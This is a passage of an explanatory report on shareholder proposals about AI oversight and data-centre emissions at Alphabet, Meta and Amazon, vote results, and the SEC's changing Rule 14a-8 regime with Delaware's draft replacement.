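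On 22 October 2025 the board also renamed the Audit and Compliance Committee the Audit Committee and moved part of its work to a new Risk and Compliance Committee. The old charter, quoted in Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *Establish a Risk Oversight Committee* (2023), listed data privacy, competition, civil and human rights, and sustainability among the risks to oversee. The revised charter, on Alphabet's *Audit Committee* page, lists only financial matters and the company's operations and infrastructure.

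The new committee's charter, on Alphabet's *Risk and Compliance Committee* page, covers "principal legal, policy, reputational and operational risks" and compliance with the law. It does not mention AI, human rights or privacy, and it excludes any risk that the full board oversees directly. The board's standard answer on AI is that the full board oversees it, so it is unclear how much responsibility the committee has for AI.

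The two committees have the same three members, and Ferguson chairs both. The new committee must meet at least four times a year, which gives compliance its own meetings but doesn't spread the work among more directors.

The new committee came out of a lawsuit in which shareholders accused Alphabet's leaders, including Page, Brin and Pichai, of antitrust violations. The parties agreed terms in April 2025, according to The D&O Diary's *Alphabet Settles Antitrust-Related Derivative Suit for $500 Million* (2025). Alphabet would spend $500 million over ten years on compliance and create a separate risk and compliance committee. At a July hearing, Judge Rita Lin saw "real value" in the committee, according to a transcript published by Alphabet (2025), but noted the plaintiffs' core allegation that insiders had captured the board. She entered final judgment on the day the board adopted the charter,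 as Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Investor Suit Ends After $500 Million Deal for Reforms* (2025) reported.

*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* instead suggests that a 2026 shareholder proposal on AI oversight led the company to create the committee. That is very unlikely, because the settlement already required the committee and the filers wrote their proposal in response to the October changes.

Those filers were the US fund manager Parnassus Investments, the Danish pension company PFA Pension and the Shareholder Association for Research & Education (SHARE), a Canadian group acting for the United Church of Canada's pension plan. They asked the board to give the Audit Committee formal oversight of the responsible development and deployment of AI, including its risks to human rights. Their request was close to Trillium's from 2024, but it emphasized human rights more and did not mention the AI Principles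 by name. Neither request included a technical safety measure.

SHARE (2026) complained that Alphabet had removed civil and human rights from the charter without adequate explanation, leaving no committee clearly responsible for them. It cited a $68 million settlement over claims that Google Assistant had recorded private conversations, and settlements of lawsuits alleging that chatbots had harmed minors. It also listed companies that had assigned AI oversight to a board committee, including Microsoft, Cisco and Meta, though Meta's charter covers generative AI only as a matter of product compliance.

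Alphabet largely repeated its 2024 answer that the full board oversaw AI, the directors had exceptional technical expertise, and broad charters kept the committees flexible. It added that the new committee would handle AI-related risks "as needed", a commitment that appears in the proxy statement but not in the charter. The board also still said its broad risk categories covered civil and human rights. A charter included those words in 2024, but the board had deleted them by 2026, which makes SHARE's complaint about accountability more persuasive than Trillium's had been.

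SHARE's proposal won 3.7% of the vote, half of what Trillium's had, and an estimated 11.5% excluding all Class B votes. A new risk committee may have satisfied some investors. SHARE had also asked for the Audit Committee to take on the duty just after the board had moved legal and policy risks elsewhere. The result was below the lowest threshold for refiling, so under Rule 14a-8 Alphabet could exclude similar proposals, including a new one from Trillium, for about three years.

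### Data centres and climate goals

Trillium did not refile its oversight proposal for 2025. It turned to the risk that the growth of AI would make Alphabet miss its climate goals, which shareholders could measure. In 2021 the company had set three goals for 2030: to reach net-zero emissions, to halve emissions from its operations and supply chain compared with 2019, and to match its electricity use with carbon-free energy around the clock.

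By the time Trillium, As You Sow and Zevin Asset Management filed their proposal, Alphabet's emissions had instead risen by 48%, as Trillium explained in ImpactAlpha's *Alphabet shareholders ask, can Big Tech scale AI*. The filers asked Alphabet to disclose each year "if and how" it would meet the goals. They also noted, in As You Sow's *Alphabet Inc* (2024), that Alphabet had described missing the goals as a risk to the company in its annual report. The proposal won 8.2% of the vote.

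The increase had reached 51% by the time of Trillium's 2026 proposal. To reach half its 2019 emissions by 2030, Alphabet would have to cut emissions from that level by about two-thirds in six years, or roughly 17% a year, while building more data centres. Trillium quoted a US government forecast that data centres would use 6.7% to 12% of the country's electricity by 2028. It also noted that the research firm BloombergNEF had raised its forecast of data centres' power demand by 36% in seven months.

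Trillium suggested that Alphabet publish contingency plans, a stress test of its strategy, its expected emissions up to 2030, and how much carbon it would need to remove from the air to offset its remaining emissions. The board answered that its annual environmental report already covered its plans, progress and difficulties, so a separate report would duplicate it. It listed investments in nuclear, geothermal and fusion energy, and acknowledged that unpredictable demand from AI made forecasting difficult.

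This reply mostly describes past results and individual projects, while Trillium asked whether they would add up to the 2030 target. The uncertainty the board described makes an exact forecast unrealistic, but uncertainty is also the usual reason to run a stress test. The board called the 2030 targets "ambitions", while Trillium called them goals and commitments.

The 2026 proposal drew 7.3% of the vote, slightly less than the year before. Both versions ask how Alphabet will meet the same 2030 targets as its data centres expand. If Alphabet tried to exclude the proposal in 2027, Trillium would therefore find it hard to argue that the two versions address different subjects.

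Investors filed the same request at Amazon and Meta in 2026. As You Sow's *Investor Concerns Mount As Big Tech's AI Power Race Threatens Credibility* (2026) lists As You Sow, the Presbyterian Church (USA), Mercy and Trillium as the filers across the three companies. Amazon's meeting was on 20 May and Meta's on 27 May, both shortly before Alphabet's. According to Insurance Journal (2026), all three boards opposed the proposal on the grounds that they already published enough about the climate. Andrea Ranger, Trillium's director of shareholder advocacy, told the publication that shareholders wanted a strategy that "preserves both climate goals and leadership in the AI economy". As You Sow criticised the companies more sharply, for not ruling out new fossil-fuel power for their data centres. The proposals asked the companies only to explain how they would keep their commitments, not to rule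 out such power.

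## Other investors filing on AI, and the SEC rules they depend on

Trillium seldom files alone. A church, a Catholic order's investment arm and As You Sow joined it in the 2026 campaign on data centres and climate. Many of the investors who file on AI know each other well, and two organisations do much to connect them.

Open MIC, which specialises in media and technology companies, helped develop Trillium's proposals on Facebook's risk oversight and Alphabet's whistleblowers. It also co-files proposals and publishes estimates of the independent vote. Trillium is now a member of ICCR, the coalition of religious investors that influenced Joan Bavaria. ICCR's members file proposals and meet companies together. In November 2025 Trillium and other members asked the US retailer Home Depot to report on the privacy risks of sharing customer data with police and other outsiders. Trillium reported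 that they met the company twice before the proposal won 8.9% of the vote.

### Requests and votes

In 2024 Arjuna Capital, Open MIC and Ekō asked Meta and Alphabet for annual reports on misinformation that generative AI produces or spreads. Each report would assess the risks to the company and the public, and explain how the company planned to deal with them and measure the results. According to Open MIC's *Majority of Independent Shareholders Support More Disclosure, Accountability at META*, the filers wanted the companies to show that they were keeping their promises about AI. Trillium's AI oversight proposal at Alphabet that year would not have given shareholders evidence of this.

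The union federation AFL-CIO treated AI mainly as a risk to workers. It asked Apple to report on its use of AI and disclose any ethical guidelines it followed. It filed similar proposals at entertainment companies, including Disney and Netflix, after Hollywood's writers and actors went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. The National Legal and Policy Center (NLPC), a conservative non-profit, asked Alphabet and Meta about the data they use to train AI models.

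| Filer | Company and year | Subject | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFL-CIO | Netflix, 2024 | Use of AI, ethical guidelines | about 43% |
| AFL-CIO | Apple, 2024 | Use of AI, ethical guidelines | 37.5% |
| Arjuna Capital | Microsoft, 2023 | AI misinformation | 21% |
| Arjuna, Open MIC, Ekō | Alphabet, 2024 | AI misinformation | 17.6% |
| Arjuna, Open MIC, Ekō | Meta, 2024 | AI misinformation | 16.7% |
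| NLPC | Alphabet, 2025 | AI training data | 12.3% |
| NLPC | Alphabet, 2026 | AI training data | 12.2% |
| NLPC | Meta, 2025 | AI training data | 9.9% |
| Vancity, a Canadian investor | Alphabet, 2026 | Misinformation | 9.3% |
| Trillium | Alphabet, 2024 | Board oversight of AI | 7.4% |
| Zevin Asset Management | Alphabet, 2026 | Data privacy | 6.0% |

The AFL-CIO's proposals won the highest percentages, but Netflix, Apple and Microsoft, unlike Meta and Alphabet, have no founder with extra votes. Open MIC calculated that the proposal for a misinformation report at Meta won 53.6% of the independent vote. The same proposal at Alphabet won at most about 57% of outside shareholders' votes, by the calculation that gave Trillium's oversight proposal 24%. By these adjusted figures, both misinformation proposals had more support than the AFL-CIO's proposal at Apple. The proxy adviser ISS recommended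 voting for the one at Meta. Norway's sovereign wealth fund and the California teachers' pension fund CalSTRS supported the Microsoft proposal.

By 2026 a misinformation proposal at Alphabet drew about half the 2024 figure. NLPC's proposal got the most support of that year's AI proposals in the table, with roughly 38% of the vote excluding all Class B shares. On the same basis, Vancity's got about 29%, Zevin's about 18%, and SHARE's proposal on AI oversight 11.5%, while Trillium's climate proposal got 22.6%. NLPC's result suggests that a question about training data can attract investors who disagree about much else, because the answer bears on both privacy and copyright.

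Mishra's *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025* presents an ISS survey of the wider field. Most of the proposals concerned social matters, such as child safety, misinformation, surveillance and effects on workers. A few each year concerned board oversight or the environment. In 2025 the number of AI-related proposals on ballots held steady, while the number of environmental and social proposals in general fell sharply. Average support for AI-related proposals declined over the period, except for the few environmental ones, but it declined less than support for environmental and social proposals generally. Trillium moved into the environmental group in 2025, when it switched from AI oversight to data centres.

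The survey counts proposals that never mention AI if the company's business depends on AI, so the steady total partly reflects how many proposals the large technology companies receive on any subject.

### The "ordinary business" exclusion

A company can leave out a proposal that deals with its ordinary business, because day-to-day decisions belong to management. SEC staff traditionally considered whether the subject was routine or raised a policy issue important enough for shareholders to vote on, and whether the proposal tried to micromanage the company.

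AI is hard to classify under this test. Choosing software and deciding which jobs to automate are routine management decisions, but they can have large effects on the public. Apple and Disney each tried to exclude the AFL-CIO's proposal as ordinary business. SEC staff refused both requests in January 2024, saying the proposal went beyond ordinary business and did not micromanage the companies. The AFL-CIO had asked for information and left decisions about AI to the companies.

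The micromanagement test helps explain why Trillium worded its algorithm proposals at Alphabet so loosely. A proposal with a precise list of required disclosures would have been easier to exclude. All the Trillium proposals in the table of Alphabet votes reached the ballot, as did its three at Facebook, so any attempt to exclude them failed.

In February 2025 SEC staff made it easier for companies to exclude proposals by issuing Staff Legal Bulletin 14M. Guidance from the Biden years had favoured proposals on issues with a "broad societal impact", whether or not the issue mattered much to the company. Under the new bulletin, the staff would consider how significant the issue was to that particular company. According to NLPC, ISS-Corporate counted 195 exclusion requests that the staff granted in 2025, up from 147 in 2024 and the most since its records began in 2007.

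Mishra cites the bulletin as one reason for the fall in environmental and social proposals. The bulletin was probably less of an obstacle to AI proposals at Alphabet and Meta, which can hardly argue that AI is insignificant to their business. A retailer or a bank could make that argument more easily.

On 17 November 2025 the SEC staff stopped answering no-action requests, except those claiming that a proposal was improper under state law, according to Deloitte's *SEC Releases Updated Statement on Exclusion of Shareholder Proposals Under Rule 14a-8* (2026). A company could still ask for a "no-objection" letter, but the staff would rely on the company's own statement that it had a reasonable basis for excluding the proposal. A filer who disagreed had to persuade the company, sue it or find another way to reach shareholders.

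### Trillium's answer at BJ's

Early in 2026, BJ's Wholesale Club asked the SEC for a no-objection letter so that it could leave Trillium's proposal on greenhouse gas emissions out of its proxy statement. Trillium told the company that it would instead use BJ's bylaws, which allow shareholders to bring business directly to the annual meeting (Trillium, 2026). Rule 14a-8's grounds for exclusion do not apply to proposals made this way. Trillium would have run its own proxy solicitation.

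Trillium's plan to add four governance proposals made this threat more serious, because investors who reject environmental proposals often support changes to how boards work. At the retailer Target in June 2026, for example, a proposal for an independent chair won 38%, while one from Trillium and Mercy Investment Services on pesticides won 17.2%. BJ's could either print one proposal it expected to defeat or face a campaign over five.

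BJ's agreed in March to print the emissions proposal. Cooley's *Shareholder Proposals*, a note from a law firm that advises companies, attributes the decision to Trillium's pressure, though it relies on Trillium's account. BJ's later promised a sustainability report, its first since 2023, in exchange for the proposal's withdrawal. The report will cover refrigerants, energy efficiency in stores and warehouses, and renewable energy. As Trillium describes it, the agreement does not restore the emissions target that BJ's abandoned.

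Trillium presents the case as proof that investors can resist an exclusion without going to court. It also acknowledges that such methods can be costly and slow, which means few filers could use them often. The threat would have been less effective at Alphabet or Meta, where the founders could defeat all five proposals.

### The 2026 season

SEC chairman Paul Atkins argued in July 2026 that the staff's withdrawal "did not create the chaos that many feared". He said that exclusions had followed the pattern of earlier years and that shareholders had sued companies only six times for excluding a proposal, according to *SEC Chairman Signals Reassessment of Rule 14a-8 Regime*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Ballotpedia reported that a mid-season analysis by the proxy adviser Glass Lewis found significantly fewer exclusions than in 2025.

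These counts measure different things. ISS-Corporate's figures for 2024 and 2025 cover requests that the staff granted, a measure that the new policy made largely meaningless. Glass Lewis's post-season analysis examined companies' notices that they intended to exclude a proposal. BJ's sent such a notice and then printed the proposal anyway. The count of six lawsuits leaves out the suit that ICCR and As You Sow filed against the SEC in March 2026, arguing that the agency changed how the rule works without following the required procedure.

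There were also fewer proposals to exclude. Gibson Dunn's *Shareholder Proposal Developments During The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026) reports that total submissions fell for the second year running, and The Conference Board's *2026 Proxy Season* (2026) reports that filings on environmental, social and workforce subjects fell by more than 30%. A low number of exclusions could therefore mean that companies showed restraint, or that investors had already given up on the proposals most at risk of exclusion. Companies had some reason for restraint, because ISS had warned that it might recommend votes against directors who did not explain an exclusion clearly, according to Altiorem's *Shareholder proposals and corporate governance in a season of regulatory uncertainty*.

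Morningstar found that average support for proposals stabilised in the year to June 2026. There were fewer proposals, however, and the average may have held steady because the weakest ones disappeared. Proxy advisers are also losing influence. After a White House order in December 2025 attacked their power, asset managers including J.P. Morgan and Wells Fargo chose to rely on them less. A recommendation like the one ISS gave the misinformation proposal at Meta may therefore win fewer votes in future.

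### The proposal to rescind Rule 14a-8

On 14 August 2026, SEC staff stopped answering exclusion requests of any kind. On 16 September, the SEC proposed abolishing Rule 14a-8. Under the proposal, *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026), state law and companies' governing documents would determine whether shareholders can put proposals on the ballot.

The SEC's main reason for proposing to rescind Rule 14a-8 is that it now believes Congress never gave it the authority for the rule, which it has applied since 1942. The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) also gives policy reasons. The SEC argues that many of the original justifications have not held up or matter less today, and that the rule is now used to influence companies in ways its drafters did not intend. It also says the rule draws it into questions of state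 law and discourages states from writing their own rules. Atkins (2026), in *Statement on Proposals to Rescind Rule 14a-8, Amend Rule 14a-4*, said the plan was "not an attempt by the Commission to silence shareholders". He expects states to compete for companies by offering sensible rules.

Business groups have wanted tighter limits for years. They usually complain that people with tiny stakes use the rule to promote political causes at other shareholders' expense. This complaint has some support, since the rule requires only small holdings and many proposals get few votes. The cost argument is weaker for large companies. *Lobby Day* (McRitchie, 2026), which argues against the plan to rescind the rule, cites an SEC estimate that rescission would save about $39.6 million a year, or $49,000 per proposal. At that rate, the ten proposals on Alphabet's 2026 ballot cost the company, one of the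 world's largest, about half a million dollars.

McRitchie objects that the SEC put no dollar value on the rule's benefits. He cites research by Cuñat, Giné and Guadalupe, who found that a company's shares earned an abnormal return of 1.3% when a governance proposal passed. The finding undermines the SEC's one-sided accounting, but it is weak evidence of the value of proposals like Trillium's at Alphabet, which ask for information on AI or climate and cannot pass. Their value would have to come from what the company discloses or changes even though the proposals fail.

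Other investors object on principle. Josh Zinner, ICCR's chief executive, called the plan "an attack on the fundamental rights of shareholders", and more than a dozen state treasurers told the SEC that it would reduce transparency, according to Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency*. Conservative filers such as NLPC would also lose this way of getting proposals onto the ballot.

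Two further changes would affect the alternatives. The first concerns proposals that a shareholder brings under a company's bylaws, as Trillium threatened to do at BJ's. Currently, if the filer gives timely notice and solicits enough shareholders, the company cannot use its general authority over the proxies it collects to vote against a proposal missing from its own card. The amendment would let the company do so for any shareholder who didn't tick a box withholding that authority, provided that the card offered the box and the company described the proposal. The SEC wants to relieve companies of the pressure to print such proposals, the same pressure that gave Trillium leverage at BJ's.

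The second change would abolish the notices through which investors publish exempt solicitations on the SEC's website. Trillium used them to argue its case at Facebook in 2018 and at Alphabet in 2024. SEC staff already object to voluntary notices, under guidance they issued in January 2026, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Shareholder Proposal Rule and Other Proxy Modernization Amendments* (2026). Investors could still circulate their letters elsewhere, but other shareholders would be less likely to find them.

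### What state law might allow

No US state currently requires companies to publish shareholder proposals, the Pulitzer Center notes. Delaware, where many large companies are incorporated, may become the first. On 9 November a council of the state's bar association published a draft law that would take effect if the SEC rescinds the rule. Corporation Law Council's *White Paper on Stockholder Proposals* (2026) sets out its terms:

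| | Rule 14a-8 | Delaware draft |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum holding | $2,000 to $25,000, depending on time held | $250,000 alone, or $1 million with up to nine co-filers |
| Proposals per meeting | No overall limit | Three at companies worth $100 billion or more, two from $50 billion, one from $30 billion, none below that |
| If there are too many | All that qualify go on the ballot | The groups holding the most voting stock get the places |
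| Opting out | Not possible | Possible if every class of voting shares agrees |

Trillium could probably meet the minimum holding at a company like Alphabet, but winning one of three places would be harder because a large pension fund could outrank it. Trillium would do better as part of a coalition like the one it formed at Facebook in 2019 with New York City and several state treasurers. The draft would stop founders with extra votes from opting out on their own, since holders of the publicly traded voting shares would have to approve the opt-out separately.

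The council argues that advisory proposals spare companies from harsher tactics, such as campaigns against directors. Its draft still needs approval from the bar association and the state legislature, and would probably come too late for the 2027 meetings. *SEC shareholder proposal changes* (Webb and Gambetta, 2026) reports that some market participants fear a "race to bottom" between states. Delaware could lose companies if its rules were much stricter than its rivals'.

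Trillium's *Newsroom* listed no separate statement on the rescission up to 5 November 2026, but the firm's general position is clear enough from its earlier statements. In March it said the November 2025 policy had shifted power from shareholders to corporations, and in 2019 Jonas Kron opposed a much milder tightening of the rule. The Shareholder Rights Group, an investors' association that listed Trillium as a member in an earlier letter to the SEC, has submitted evidence against the rescission.

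The SEC closed its public consultation on 20 November. As of 1 December it had not adopted the proposal, but McRitchie says a final vote could come before the 2027 season. A court challenge could then delay the change. Opponents are asking the SEC to keep the current rule for proposals already submitted, so investors filing for 2027 do not yet know which rules will apply.
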